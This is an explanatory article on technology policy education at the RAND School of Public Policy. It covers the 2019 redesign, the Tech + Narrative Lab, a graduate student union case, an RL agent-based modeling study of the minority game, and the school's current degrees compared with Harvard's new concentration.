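# Technology policy teaching at the RAND School of Public Policy and its Tech + Narrative Lab

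## The school and its 2019 plan to bring technologists into public policy

The RAND School of Public Policy is a private graduate school in Santa Monica, California, and Arlington, Virginia. It is part of RAND, a nonprofit that researches public problems, from national security to health care, for government and other clients. The school teaches policy analysis, which uses evidence and formal methods to compare what a government or other body could do about a problem. Two notable ventures in its teaching of technology policy, a field that includes artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, are the Tech + Narrative Lab, where students applied new technologies to policy problems, and the Master of Technology Policy, a degree that started in 2025. The lab was part of a larger plan, announced in January 2019, to change whom the school trained and how.

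RAND wrote most of the public information about the school. The main outside evidence comes from a labor dispute, the school's accreditor and a radio station in Alaska.

### A graduate school inside a research organization

Most of the school's teachers are RAND researchers. In an interview published by RAND (2026), the dean, Nancy Staudt, said that they spend the day on current policy questions and then teach students how to analyze them. RAND (2024) promotes the school as the only graduate program in the world that shares premises with a policy think tank. This arrangement shapes the education, since students learn from practicing analysts and doctoral students support themselves by working on RAND's research projects.

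The school opened in 1970 as the RAND Graduate Institute, one of eight schools that started the first American graduate programs in public policy in the early 1970s. It awarded its first doctorate in 1974 and won accreditation in 1975. It became the RAND Graduate School in 1987 and the Frederick S. Pardee RAND Graduate School in 2004, named after a former RAND researcher who had given it money. In 2024 it opened a second campus in Arlington, close to the Pentagon, with a new master's degree in national security policy. It took its present name, the RAND School of Public Policy, in 2025.

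The school is small. Its doctoral students' union election in July 2023 had 122 eligible voters. In July 2026, WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy*, the accreditor's listing, gave 203 full-time-equivalent graduate students. The figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only students who worked as researchers, and the school added two master's degrees between the two dates. Doctoral classes may have shrunk. An undated RAND page from the years of the Pardee name puts the yearly intake at about 30 students, from about 150 full applications, while a 2024 recruiting notice, Pardee RAND Graduate School's *Ph.D. Graduate Student in Policy Analysis*, was for 10 to 20 new Ph.D. students a year.

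### On-the-job training

The school calls the paid work on-the-job training, and it counts towards both the M.Phil. (a master's degree that students can take on the way to the doctorate) and the Ph.D. RAND wins money for a project and appoints a principal investigator to lead it. Students look for places on projects through what is in effect an internal labor market, and the investigator assigns their work. Students start as apprentices and take on more responsibility later.

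Students' pay depends on the hours they work. They record their time in RAND's timekeeping system and code each entry, much as the research staff do. Thelen, Stanevich and Harriger write in *NLRB Reaffirms that Graduate Students Are Statutory Employees under NLRA* that a student who works fewer hours than the fellowship requires owes RAND money, and one who works more keeps the extra pay. According to the student handbook, the fellowship is "not a grant" and "comes with a work requirement."

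In its 2024 notice, the school promised "upward of $30,000" in the first year and beyond, plus scholarships, health insurance and paid parental leave. Oddly, the notice does not state how many days of work a degree requires, which an applicant would need to know to judge how much of a doctorate is study and how much is employment.

### The union case

In December 2022 the students petitioned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections in private workplaces, for an election on joining the United Auto Workers. RAND objected that they were students, not employees. In June 2023 a board official ruled that they were employees and approved the election (Brill, 2023, *Rand Grad School Students Can Unionize, NLRB Official Says*). NLRB's *Recent Election Results* gives the tally of 26 July 2023 as 51 votes for the union and 26 against. UAW Region 6's *GRADUATE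 STUDENT RESEARCHERS AT THE RAND CORP. VOTE TO UNIONIZE* mistakenly reports that 66 percent of everyone in the unit voted yes. The 51 votes were 66 percent of the ballots counted and about 42 percent of those who could have voted.

RAND then asked the full board to review the ruling. The main precedent was the board's 2016 Columbia University decision, which held that students are employees if the university directs their work and pays them for it. RAND argued that it did not necessarily direct its students' work and drew no significant material benefit from it. It also cited the board's finding that graduate students on fellowships at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were not employees. RAND's students, like MIT's, could choose their research area and the faculty they worked with.

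On 9 August 2024 the board refused the review. As Thelen and colleagues explain, the board found that the MIT students pursued their own educational goals and had only to make academic progress, whereas RAND paid its students only if they did the work. Being free to pick a project did not change whom the work was for. The board also found that the students' work advanced a key part of RAND's business, but added that the legal test does not require this, because it depends on whether someone works for pay, not on whether the work is valuable.

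As a fallback, RAND argued that even if the students were employees, they had too much in common with the research staff to form their own union unit. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, and doing so is proper, but these two cannot both describe the school fairly. The board rejected both. It found "significant functional integration" between students and research staff, with students contributing to the analysis that RAND presents to clients. But it allowed a separate unit because the students had their own section and supervisors, hourly pay, different benefits and a different working year, and some of their work required less skill.

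RAND's recruiters had told applicants that students work side by side with its experts and make "a real impact on policy." Its lawyers played that work down, but the board's view was closer to the recruiters', which reflects well on the school even though the outcome is awkward for RAND as an employer. The 2024 notice says that students work on projects "of the student's choice," but the case shows that they choose among jobs RAND has the money to offer. A student who wants to learn about machine learning this way therefore needs one of those jobs to call for it.

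The election case is closed, but bargaining over a first contract did not go smoothly. On 28 October 2024 the union charged RAND with refusing to bargain in good faith and with changing terms on its own. The board approved the withdrawal of that charge on 21 January 2025, according to NLRB's *The Rand Corporation, Pardee Rand Graduate School*. The docket gives no reason. The parties may have settled, or the union may have expected to lose. No signed contract has come to light since. In March 2026 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop recognizing a union of about 5,000 early-career researchers, on the ground that they are not employees. *NIH Signals Potential Shift in Grad Student Employee Status Under NLRA*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, treats this as a possible sign of what the labor board will do about graduate students, but that forecast does not concern RAND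 in particular.

### The redesign of 2019

The plan to remake the school predates the dispute. In an announcement dated 7 January 2019 (RAND, 2019), the school traced the plan to a question it had begun asking nearly five years earlier: what would a public policy school look like if it were built from the ground up to open in 2030? Susan Marquis had been dean since 2009.

The announcement opens by criticizing the whole field. It says that the policy programs of the early 1970s rested on economic theory and assumed that the federal government would solve problems, and that most of them had hardly changed. Meanwhile, private companies such as Facebook and Apple had moved ahead of the government on questions like privacy, and artificial intelligence and machine learning were producing both solutions and problems that nobody had thought of before. The announcement also faults policy schools for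 teaching students to find an answer but leaving others to carry it out. These claims are plausible, but the announcement gives little support for them and no evidence about how graduates of the old programs had fared or what employers found missing in them. It argues that this school should go first because a small school inside RAND is free of the constraints of a big university.

The plan divided the school's teaching into three "streams of study and action" and gave ethics and communication more attention in all of them. One stream, Research and Analysis, expanded the existing program. It would keep the rigorous methods but take on messier social problems, and students would design policies and mechanisms as well as assess them.

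The new Technologist stream would bring in computer scientists, software engineers and other technical professionals to work between technology and policy. Its centerpiece would be a physical lab, later the Tech + Narrative Lab, for trying out machine learning, virtual reality and digital gaming. The school wanted to "develop new applications, new tools" that would help to solve problems, and to borrow some of Silicon Valley's energy. Technology appears in this passage mainly as something for policy people to use. There is less about how governments should regulate it, the more common meaning of "technology policy", although the complaint about privacy had pointed toward regulation.

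Policy in Action, the third stream, focused on carrying out policies. The school planned to form partnerships of ten years or more with a handful of communities that seldom get such help. Students, faculty and RAND researchers would live there for months or even years, working with local leaders to put recommendations into practice.

One kind of class, the policy-and-action design studio, was to bring all the students together. The school took the idea from architecture schools. The class splits into small teams that all work on the same large problem (the announcement's example is homelessness). Each team presents a proposal, and the teams criticize one another's work, revise their own, and present again. The school hoped that repeated rounds would lead to proposals that were viable as well as new. Unlike students training on the job at RAND, who join a project team with one leader and one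 approach, studio students see several teams attempt the same problem and have to defend their choices to people who made different ones. That was presumably much of the attraction for a class that mixed engineers with community workers.

### What came of the plan

Parts of the plan were already being tried when the school announced it in January 2019. Photographs published with the announcement show students presenting pilot projects for a technology lab at a 2017 open house, and Ann Pendleton-Jullian teaching a first-year studio class. The school promised the "first full class" for 2020, but there is no outside confirmation that a class entered under the three streams that year. The accreditor, WSCUC, renewed the school's accreditation for ten years in February 2021 (*February 2021 Commission Actions*, 2021), but that decision covered the institution as a whole.

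The community stream is the best documented outside RAND, through local coverage of its work in Sitka, a small town in southeast Alaska. In September 2020, the local radio station KCAW reported that the school had formed a ten-year partnership with the Sitka Sound Science Center and that three doctoral students were in town, one of them studying food security (*Science Center partners with public policy program to bring externships to Sitka*, 2020). Two more were there the next spring, one placed with the Sitka Conservation Society and the other with the Sitka Food Co-op (KCAW, *Pardee externship students discuss work in Sitka*, 2021). Another three followed that summer. The other two communities the school had chosen for the decade were Pittsburgh and Los Angeles (KCAW, *Doctoral students partner with local organizations for six week externships*, 2021).

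At least at the start, the school kept its promises about which communities it would work in and how long it would commit to them. But students stayed for six weeks, well short of the months or years described in the announcement. Six weeks is long enough to do useful work for a food co-op, but hardly long enough for the slow work of seeing a policy through, which the stream was supposed to teach.

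The last of these reports dates from August 2021. Marquis left at the end of September, and Staudt succeeded her. The third stream also changed its name. The Volcker Alliance, a partner organization that supported the project, calls it the "Community-Partnered Policy and Action stream" on an undated page titled *Hacking Public Service*. The page describes the stream working with the Tech + Narrative Lab on ways to attract more varied applicants to government jobs. It also mentions an earlier event about recovery from the pandemic, so it almost certainly dates from 2020 or later.

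Later descriptions of the school omit the streams, though neither RAND nor the school seems to have announced their end. When Staudt explained in the 2026 interview what makes the school different, she spoke of researchers as teachers and of applied skills, but did not mention streams. RAND's current summary, *Educational Opportunities*, describes the school by its degrees: master's programs in technology policy and national security policy, and the M.Phil. and Ph.D. in policy analysis. Some of the thinking of 2019 may survive in the coursework. RAND's undated admissions page lists technology and society, and ethics, among the required subjects, but it is unclear whether the redesign put them there. The new administration probably stopped using streams to organize the school and built separate degrees instead. A software engineer who wanted to move into policy would now apply for a master's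 degree rather than the Technologist stream planned in 2019.

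## The Tech + Narrative Lab and what was made there

The lab at the center of the Technologist stream existed, at least in name, before the school announced the stream. Students showed "Tech Lab Pilot" projects at the school's open house in 2017. The lab had its final name and a director, Todd Richmond, by 27 December 2018, when IEEE (2018), the engineers' professional association, published an interview with him in a series on virtual reality. Eleven days later, RAND was still describing a physical lab as a future plan. The Tech + Narrative Lab therefore probably began as a director, a name and some student work, and got its room and machines later. No account of an opening day has been found.

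The same is true of most of what students made there. IEEE introduced the lab as a developer of immersive simulations for education and training but didn't name any. No public source seems to describe a finished project, with results, and credit it to the lab. Much more is known about the lab's two directors, what they thought such a lab was for, and the research one of them was doing at the time.

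### Purpose and people

*Dr. Osonde Osoba*, a short biography of the lab's co-director published by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, gives the clearest statement of the lab's purpose. It says the lab applies new technologies to policy problems and explains what those technologies mean for policy. For example, a student might train a program to predict which restaurants a city should inspect, then study what happens to restaurant owners when the city lets a program decide. The lab's 2019 announcement had focused on applying technology to policy problems.

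Richmond's motto was "applications and implications," which led him into public policy, according to TechTarget's *Todd Richmond*. The motto matches the lab's two tasks closely enough to suggest that he helped write them.

The meaning of "narrative" is less clear, because neither RAND nor the directors seem to have defined it in public. Richmond came closest in the IEEE interview, when he said that people have had hundreds of years to work out how to tell a story inside the edges of a screen, and that virtual and augmented reality "essentially destroy those boundaries." A film director decides what the audience looks at, but someone wearing a headset can turn around and miss something important. This suggests that "narrative" meant the craft of telling a story in a medium without a frame. It could equally have meant explaining a technology to the people who must decide what to do about it,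 which is the lab's second task. The name may have been chosen because it covers both meanings.

*We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks*, a RAND fundraising page, describes the lab as open to students, RAND researchers and outside collaborators. The Volcker Alliance, which worked with the lab on recruiting for government jobs, would count as an outside collaborator. On the page, RAND asks donors to support its work on emerging technologies in general, arguing that people's ability to misuse technology "greatly exceeds our ability to govern it." RAND presents the lab there as a place for understanding new technologies and lists regulation and security as separate themes. The page gives no budget for the lab and names no donor, so it is unknown who paid for it. The lab's equipment and any courses it ran are also unknown.

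Richmond was an unusual hire for a policy school. He trained as a chemist, with a doctorate from Caltech and a postdoctoral fellowship in protein engineering, and began teaching with multimedia and the web as a chemistry professor at the Claremont Colleges. That work led him to the University of Southern California (USC), where he led the Mixed Reality Lab and the Advanced Prototypes group at the Institute for Creative Technologies. A local newspaper profile from those years, Playa Vista Direct's *Todd Richmond builds ‘the coolest stuff in the world’*, describes his team building virtual and augmented reality, artificial intelligence and virtual humans years before these technologies reached the market. The Mixed Reality Lab kept its outdated headsets and game controllers in glass cases.

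He kept his ties to USC. The university's profile, *Todd Richmond*, describes him as both director of the Tech + Narrative Lab and research faculty at USC's film school. It also lists him as a co-principal investigator on World in a Cell. That is a USC project, so his work on it can't simply be counted as the lab's output.

Osoba, one of the lab's two directors, was already a senior researcher at RAND. He used machine learning to build mathematical models of how people behave when their health is at stake, including whether they get vaccinated or keep their distance from others. The other director built things for people to look at and walk around in.

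### Virtual reality for training

Richmond's main argument about virtual reality was that training simulations should look plainer than games. In the IEEE interview, he said that makers of "serious" applications are accountable to a ground truth. Entertainment has no such standard, and its makers use the term "game physics" for motion that breaks Newton's laws. A racing game can be more fun if it lets a truck take a corner at an impossible speed, but a soldier who trained on that game would learn false information about how the truck handles.

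Richmond preferred training simulations that simplify the world to ones that copy it as closely as possible. "We're big fans of abstraction," he said, because the job is to find out what a person really needs to practice, and beautiful graphics can get in the way. This is sensible, and it would suit a small school that could never match a game studio's budget. But it is hard for a designer to know which details are safe to remove. The only sure way to find out is to train some people with the plain version and others with something else, then compare how they do afterwards. Richmond did not describe such a test in the interview.

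Researchers elsewhere had run similar comparisons. RAND's *Simulation-Based Training*, an overview of its projects in the field, lists a 2017 randomized trial by Deepika Mohan and colleagues with emergency department doctors at hospitals that are not trauma centers. Some played a video game designed to improve their decisions about which injured patients to transfer, and others used conventional educational apps. The game players made better decisions in a simulated test. The estimated effect was large, but so imprecise that the true benefit could have been small, and the trial did not show whether the doctors would do better with real patients.

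The same overview covers a virtual-reality prototype for training police officers to make decisions under stress, and a mobile game for first responders in the Department of Homeland Security. RAND lists the researcher Susan Straus as the contact for both and does not mention the lab, so neither can be credited to it, though both would have suited it.

### Simulated people who learn

Osoba's research shows in much more detail what applying AI to policy meant to one of the directors. In *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models*, Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) asked whether programs that learn from experience could stand in for people in policy simulations. Osoba gives a RAND address on the title page and does not mention the lab there, so this is best treated as his own research with colleagues.

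These simulations are agent-based models, which are computer programs containing many simulated people, called agents, who each follow a rule for making decisions and affect one another. An analyst changes a policy, such as the price of a vaccine, and observes how the whole population responds. A small change to the agents' rules can produce a completely different forecast.

Modelers usually write the rules by hand or fit them to data on past behavior. Fitting assumes that people will keep behaving as they did, which is a poor assumption if the model is meant to show how they respond to something new. A third method simulates the steps of human thought, but in more detail than a policy question needs, and often the data cannot show which version of those steps is right.

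Osoba and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. The modeler specifies what the agent can observe, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. The agent, here a neural network, learns how to act from those rewards.

Their first experiment used the minority game, a standard puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of the town turns up. In each round, 301 players choose 0 or 1, and those in the smaller group win. Players learn which side won, but not by how much. The authors treat the game as a simplified version of the problem in models of flu vaccination and tax evasion, where a person's best choice also depends on what everyone else does. For example, you gain less from a flu shot if nearly all of your neighbors are vaccinated.

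An ordinary player in this experiment remembers which side won the last two rounds, so there are four possible memories (00, 01, 10 and 11). A strategy lists a choice for each memory, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Each player draws two at random at the start. After every round, a strategy earns a point if it would have picked the winning side, and the player follows whichever of the two has more points.

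The researchers put one learning agent among 300 of these players. Although the players' strategies are random, the winning side settles into a repeating cycle of eight rounds: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Remembering the last three rounds is enough to predict the next one, but remembering only two doesn't help, because each pair of results is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1 in every cycle. The table, derived from the published cycle, shows this, and its last column shows the same for a population in which 0 and 1 are swapped.

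| Last three winners | Next winner | Next winner with 0 and 1 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learning agent took the last three winners as input. Its small network had four hidden layers of 20 units each and trained for 400 steps. The researchers repeated the exercise ten times, each with a new set of 300 opponents and a newly trained agent, and found that the agent learned to pick the winning side every time.

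This victory is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent could remember one more round than its opponents, and that advantage is decisive in this game. Anyone who followed the middle column of the table would also win every round. But the agent found that rule by itself, from wins and losses alone.

The researchers then tested a trained agent against 100 other randomly drawn populations. The labels sometimes caused it to play badly, even though each population was also perfectly predictable. For example, an agent that had learned the middle column would be right in only four of the eight cases when playing against the swapped population.

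Next they gave the agent a new population at every training step, hoping that it would learn to handle all of them. It still could not win every round, because it cannot tell from three results which population it is facing. After 1, 1, 0, for example, the winning choice is 0 in one population and 1 in another. If those two populations were equally common, no rule based on the last three winners could be right more than 75 percent of the time. The researchers also tried a memory of five rounds, and attributed the remaining sharp drops in score to ties. When the other 300 players split evenly, the agent always loses, because the side it joins becomes the majority.

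For a policy analyst, the most useful finding is that agents have trouble with strangers. An agent can look highly intelligent in the simulated society where it trained, then do badly in one that differs only in what the choices are called. A new policy changes a society much more than that. Osoba and colleagues respond that agents, unlike a fixed rule, can keep learning after the rules of the society change.

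Learning is harder when many agents learn at once, because each is adapting to others that are also changing. To deal with this, the researchers gave the agents a shared evaluator during training, a central program that helped them judge their choices, and removed it afterwards. This makes the mathematics more stable, but real people deciding whether to get a flu shot have no equivalent. In another version of the minority game, the researchers trained three of the ten players and left the other seven with the ordinary rule. They report that learning agents could outperform the standard ones both in this game and in a simulation of influenza.

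A high score in the minority game does not show that such agents behave like people. The authors say that their agents can represent real decisions if the modeler knows what people value and can write it down. That condition is hard to meet. For vaccination, the modeler would have to put numbers on the fear of side effects, the nuisance of an appointment and concern for an elderly parent. People also make mistakes that an agent trained to maximize its reward would learn to avoid, and sometimes the analyst needs to predict those mistakes. The work produced a set of simulations and reusable agent designs for other policy researchers, but the minority game itself does not lead to any recommendation about vaccines or taxes.

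Since 2020, large language models have given modelers a way to simulate people without writing a reward. A modeler can describe a person in words and ask the model what that person would do, but someone still has to check the answers against what real people do. RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) reports that William Marcellino, a linguist who was training computers to find patterns in text long before ChatGPT, is in charge of a growing collection of AI tools built for RAND's own research. The school had wanted a special lab for making new tools in 2019, but by 2026 making them was a normal part of research at RAND.

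### Whether the lab still operates

The evidence on whether the lab still exists is weak either way. In November 2025 RAND's fundraising page was still online and described the lab in the present tense. But the page called it "Pardee RAND's" lab, using the name that the school gave up that year, so the text may have been old. In July 2026 RAND's summary of its educational programs didn't mention the lab, but it described the school in only one sentence, which left little room for such details.

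RAND does not seem to have announced a closure. The school no longer mentions the stream that the lab was supposed to anchor, and the lab may have ended with it, but that is a guess. Applicants who hope to work there can ask the school whether the lab still exists.

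## Courses and degrees in technology policy today

Students can now study technology policy at the school through a short master's degree or through the longer M.Phil. and Ph.D. The longer degrees are broader, but their students do paid work at RAND, and some already study how governments should deal with advanced AI.

### The Master of Technology Policy

The Master of Technology Policy began in 2025, a year after the school's master's degree in national security policy. WSCUC lists the technology policy degree at the main campus in Santa Monica, and WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy, DC Campus* lists it in Arlington. Students attend in person at both campuses.

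According to RAND's recruiting newsletter *Want to Change the World?* (September 2025), students can enroll full time or part time, and the fastest finish in nine months. RAND also promises "generous scholarships," but applicants can learn little from that without knowing the tuition. They can check the tuition and required courses on the degree's page on the school's website before applying.

The degree takes nine months, which is very little time for a subject this wide. According to the British Council, which describes the school for people taking the IELTS English test, students explore the opportunities and policy implications of new technologies in fields such as health care and information science. For example, software that reads a hospital's scans could speed up diagnosis, but it raises policy questions such as who pays when it misses a tumor and whether a regulator must approve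 every update. A student could easily spend nine months on that case alone, so the degree probably suits people who already know one field well and want to learn how policy is made in it.

It is unclear how much research master's students get to do. The RAND School of Public Policy's website, *Public Policy Graduate Programs*, says that all the degrees "incorporate real-world policy research," which could mean joining a RAND project or studying a finished one in class. It may not include the on-the-job training that M.Phil. and Ph.D. students get, since many research projects last longer than the nine months of a master's degree.

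Full-time students who started in 2025 could have graduated by the summer of 2026, which is too recent to show whether the degree helps people get technology policy jobs or advance in the ones they had. The accreditor's enrollment figure is for the whole school, not this degree alone. *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the RAND School of Public Policy tenth in public policy analysis in 2026, a ranking the school advertises, but it covers policy analysis in general and is not evidence about a technology degree that was then about a year old.

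### Adding national security

Students can combine the technology degree with the Master of National Security Policy, and the RAND School of Public Policy says they can earn both "in as little as 18 months." The national security degree is meant for people starting or advancing careers in national and foreign policy.

The two subjects overlap a good deal. For example, a government considering a limit on sales of advanced computer chips to a rival needs to know how many chips the rival would need to train a powerful AI system, and whether older chips would do. It also needs to guess how the rival would respond, perhaps by smuggling chips or building its own. An analyst trained in only one subject could answer half of these questions and get the policy wrong.

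The 18-month dual degree may save students only a summer, since each master's takes at least nine months on its own. A student who began in September and took the degrees over two normal academic years, with the summer off between them, would finish about 21 months after starting. To finish in 18 months, that student would have to study through the summer or count some courses towards both degrees. Applicants have reason to ask which applies, because shared courses would mean less teaching for each degree, while summer classes would rule out a summer job or internship.

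Master's degrees make up a growing share of the school's programs. RAND's September 2025 newsletter listed four programs, two of which were new master's degrees. By December 2026 the school's website listed a fifth, the Master of Policy Analysis.

### Technology in the M.Phil. and Ph.D.

The M.Phil. and Ph.D. are degrees in policy analysis, and technology is one required subject among several. An undated RAND page lists the others as policy analysis, economics, quantitative and qualitative analysis, social and behavioral sciences, and ethics. A student who cares only about AI would spend much of the coursework on other subjects. That is reasonable for a policy analyst, who would use economics and statistics to find out whether a rule about AI had done any good.

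The same page mentions "a rotating selection of 75 electives," including new and emerging topics. That is a lot for such a small school, but because the electives rotate, a student who applies because of a course on machine learning may find that it isn't offered while they are enrolled. The page was written to attract donors and is at least a year old, so it is a poor guide to what the school will teach next year.

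By April 2020, the school had looked at its AI teaching in some detail. *PRGS AI Ethics for Researchers and Future Policy Makers* (Pardee RAND Graduate School, 2020) describes a grant-funded project to examine university AI courses, particularly the school's own, and find out what kept ethics out of them. The project was also meant to produce an annotated syllabus in modules that could be added to existing courses. A statistics teacher, for example, could add a week on biased data without creating a new class. It is unclear whether the school's teachers used the modules.

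For a time, the school had something like a formal concentration in technology. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Mohammad Ahmadi*, an undated profile, describes Ahmadi as a doctoral fellow in the school's "Technology Applications and Implications Stream." This is almost certainly the 2019 Technologist stream under a new name that matches Todd Richmond's motto. The profile is also evidence from outside RAND that the stream had at least one student. The streams are apparently gone, so a doctoral student who wants to specialize in technology has to do so mainly through electives, research projects and the dissertation.

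### From the classroom to AI research

Some students have a more specific title. Aris Richardson, for example, is a Ph.D. student and a Technology and Security Policy Scholar at the school, according to her RAND staff profile. She works on international strategy for the risk of losing control of advanced AI, where a system acts in ways its makers cannot stop or correct. She is also interested in competition between the United States and China and in the regulation of compute, the chips and machine time that AI needs. Her first degree was in psychology.

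Gaurav Sett has two degrees in computer science from Georgia Tech. RAND's *Gaurav Sett* records that he was a fellow at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center before he became a Ph.D. student, and that he studies the national security effects of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Mahta Emrani, an M.Phil. student, had spent more than 20 years in market research. RAND's *Mahta Emrani* describes her interest in the unintended consequences of new technologies, especially for education, work, equality and privacy. All three students are also assistant policy researchers at RAND. Their profiles show that the school takes people into this work from very different backgrounds, though three profiles are too few to show what a typical student does.

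RAND has since built a larger center, the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), on the work of the Meselson Center and the center where Sett was a fellow. Students at the school take part in RAND CAST's research, but RAND does not state on the center's page how many do or whether any are master's students.

RAND CAST's research areas give a fair idea of the AI work a student might find at RAND. Its compute researchers estimate how much computing power frontier AI needs and study how governments could use access to that power as a policy tool, which is very close to Richardson's interests. Another group works on cybersecurity, studying how to protect advanced AI systems from attackers and what those systems could do in a cyberattack. Others work on AI's demand for electricity and on legal and policy options for governing technology. Three of the eight research areas are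 about biology, including early detection of outbreaks and the danger of "mirror life," a possible form of life built from mirror images of the usual molecules.

People can also do AI policy research at RAND without enrolling in the school. RAND CAST has a fellowship in Washington that is open to people ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, according to the listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. Fellows do research in the center's areas with guidance from RAND's experts. The fellowship seems more direct for someone who mainly wants to try AI policy research. The school adds courses, a degree and, for doctoral students, a dissertation.

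RAND CAST starts much of its research on its own initiative, with donors' money, so it can study questions that a government client might never raise, such as how people could lose control of AI. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records one such gift of $2.5 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in May 2025, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He divided it among several initiatives, including the school and "a technology policy training program." The grant record lists those two separately, so the training program may well not be the master's degree.

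The head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance recommended the gift. Nothing in the record suggests that the donor influenced anyone's findings. Still, if donors pay for a large share of the AI projects, their concerns will affect which problems students work on, as clients' concerns do elsewhere at RAND.

Students have also studied how government agencies could use AI. *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in March 2024, examines how agencies that award research grants could use AI to make their decisions more efficient, transparent and objective. Steven Popper chaired the dissertation committee, and the other members were Osonde Osoba, the lab's former co-director, and Luke Matthews.

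The three aims can conflict. A program trained on past awards might sort applications in minutes but favor the same universities that reviewers have always favored, which would be efficient but not objective. The question is also worded as if agencies should use AI, and a policy analyst might want to settle that first. Ahmadi works on similar questions. His profile at the IBM Center for The Business of Government lists a report on the opportunities and challenges of AI in government purchasing, where agencies struggle to define what they need, set prices and oversee contractors.

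### AI as a tool for students

In a June 2026 interview with RAND, the dean, Nancy Staudt, described the school's "dual approach" to AI. She said some teachers use it in their classes, and the school encourages students to use it "as they learn and think through ideas and topics." She also wants clear guidelines and wants students to understand AI's limits, so that they graduate with skills of their own and do not rely on it for everything.

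The position is sensible, and most universities could agree to it. The guidelines are harder to get right, and she did not describe them. A student who asks an AI model to explain a regression is using it to learn. If the student has the model choose the regression, run it and write up the result, the work may be better, but the student may have learned nothing. Both uses are "using AI effectively," and a teacher has to decide which earns a grade.

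The question is more pressing at RAND than at most schools because RAND is building AI to do research. RAND CAST is working on "AI analysts" to carry out the center's own work "at machine speed and scale." Such systems may be best at the tasks beginners usually get, such as cleaning data or summarizing earlier studies. RAND could respond by giving students harder work sooner, or it could find that it needs fewer students, which would be a problem for doctoral students who depend on that work. There is no sign of either yet.

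RAND's researchers also bring their current work on AI into the school. In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), a podcast host introduces Michael Mazarr as one of the experts students learn from. Mazarr argues that success in the AI age depends on more than chips, models and data centers, and that the countries best able to absorb AI's social shocks may do best.

### Harvard's new concentration

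Harvard Kennedy School, a much larger policy school, began testing a technology policy concentration within its master's in public policy in autumn 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Pilots Tech Policy Concentration for MPP Students* (2026) reports that applicants must show experience with introductory statistics and a programming language, which the school's other policy concentrations do not require. Students skip the basic statistics course and start in a more advanced sequence that includes machine learning and AI.

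After that they take 22 credits in technology. These include a class on using generative AI to solve public problems, a survey course that the school was still developing, a short module on digital government and two electives. They also attend a seminar connected to their capstone, a policy analysis that every master's student completes. This year's catalog has classes on AI governance, cybersecurity, the geopolitics of AI and competition among big technology companies.

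Harvard states explicitly what technical skill it expects at the start. The RAND School's advertising emphasizes research, taught by working researchers. Harvard's sequence looks like the better fit for a programmer who wants to keep building models while learning how government works. Someone with a job to return to may prefer a nine-month degree. A person who wants to spend years on AI policy research has more reason to consider RAND's Ph.D. than either master's program.

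Ann-Katrin Reuel, an incoming assistant professor who helped design Harvard's concentration, told The Harvard Crimson that people in this field need to understand enough AI, law and economics to make good decisions, and that no single class can teach it. That breadth is a challenge for any short degree. Her colleague Stephen Casper worried that Harvard might end up with something "responsibly unambitious or standard" when the subject changes so fast. The RAND School has an advantage here, at least in principle, because teachers who also work on current AI projects will notice when last year's lectures are out of date.

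Harvard has not yet decided to go as far as the RAND School. It hired the consulting firm EY-Parthenon to study the market for a possible full degree in technology and public policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Hired EY-Parthenon to Study Demand for Tech Policy Degree* (2026). The study included interviews with employers, whose answers would also interest the RAND School.
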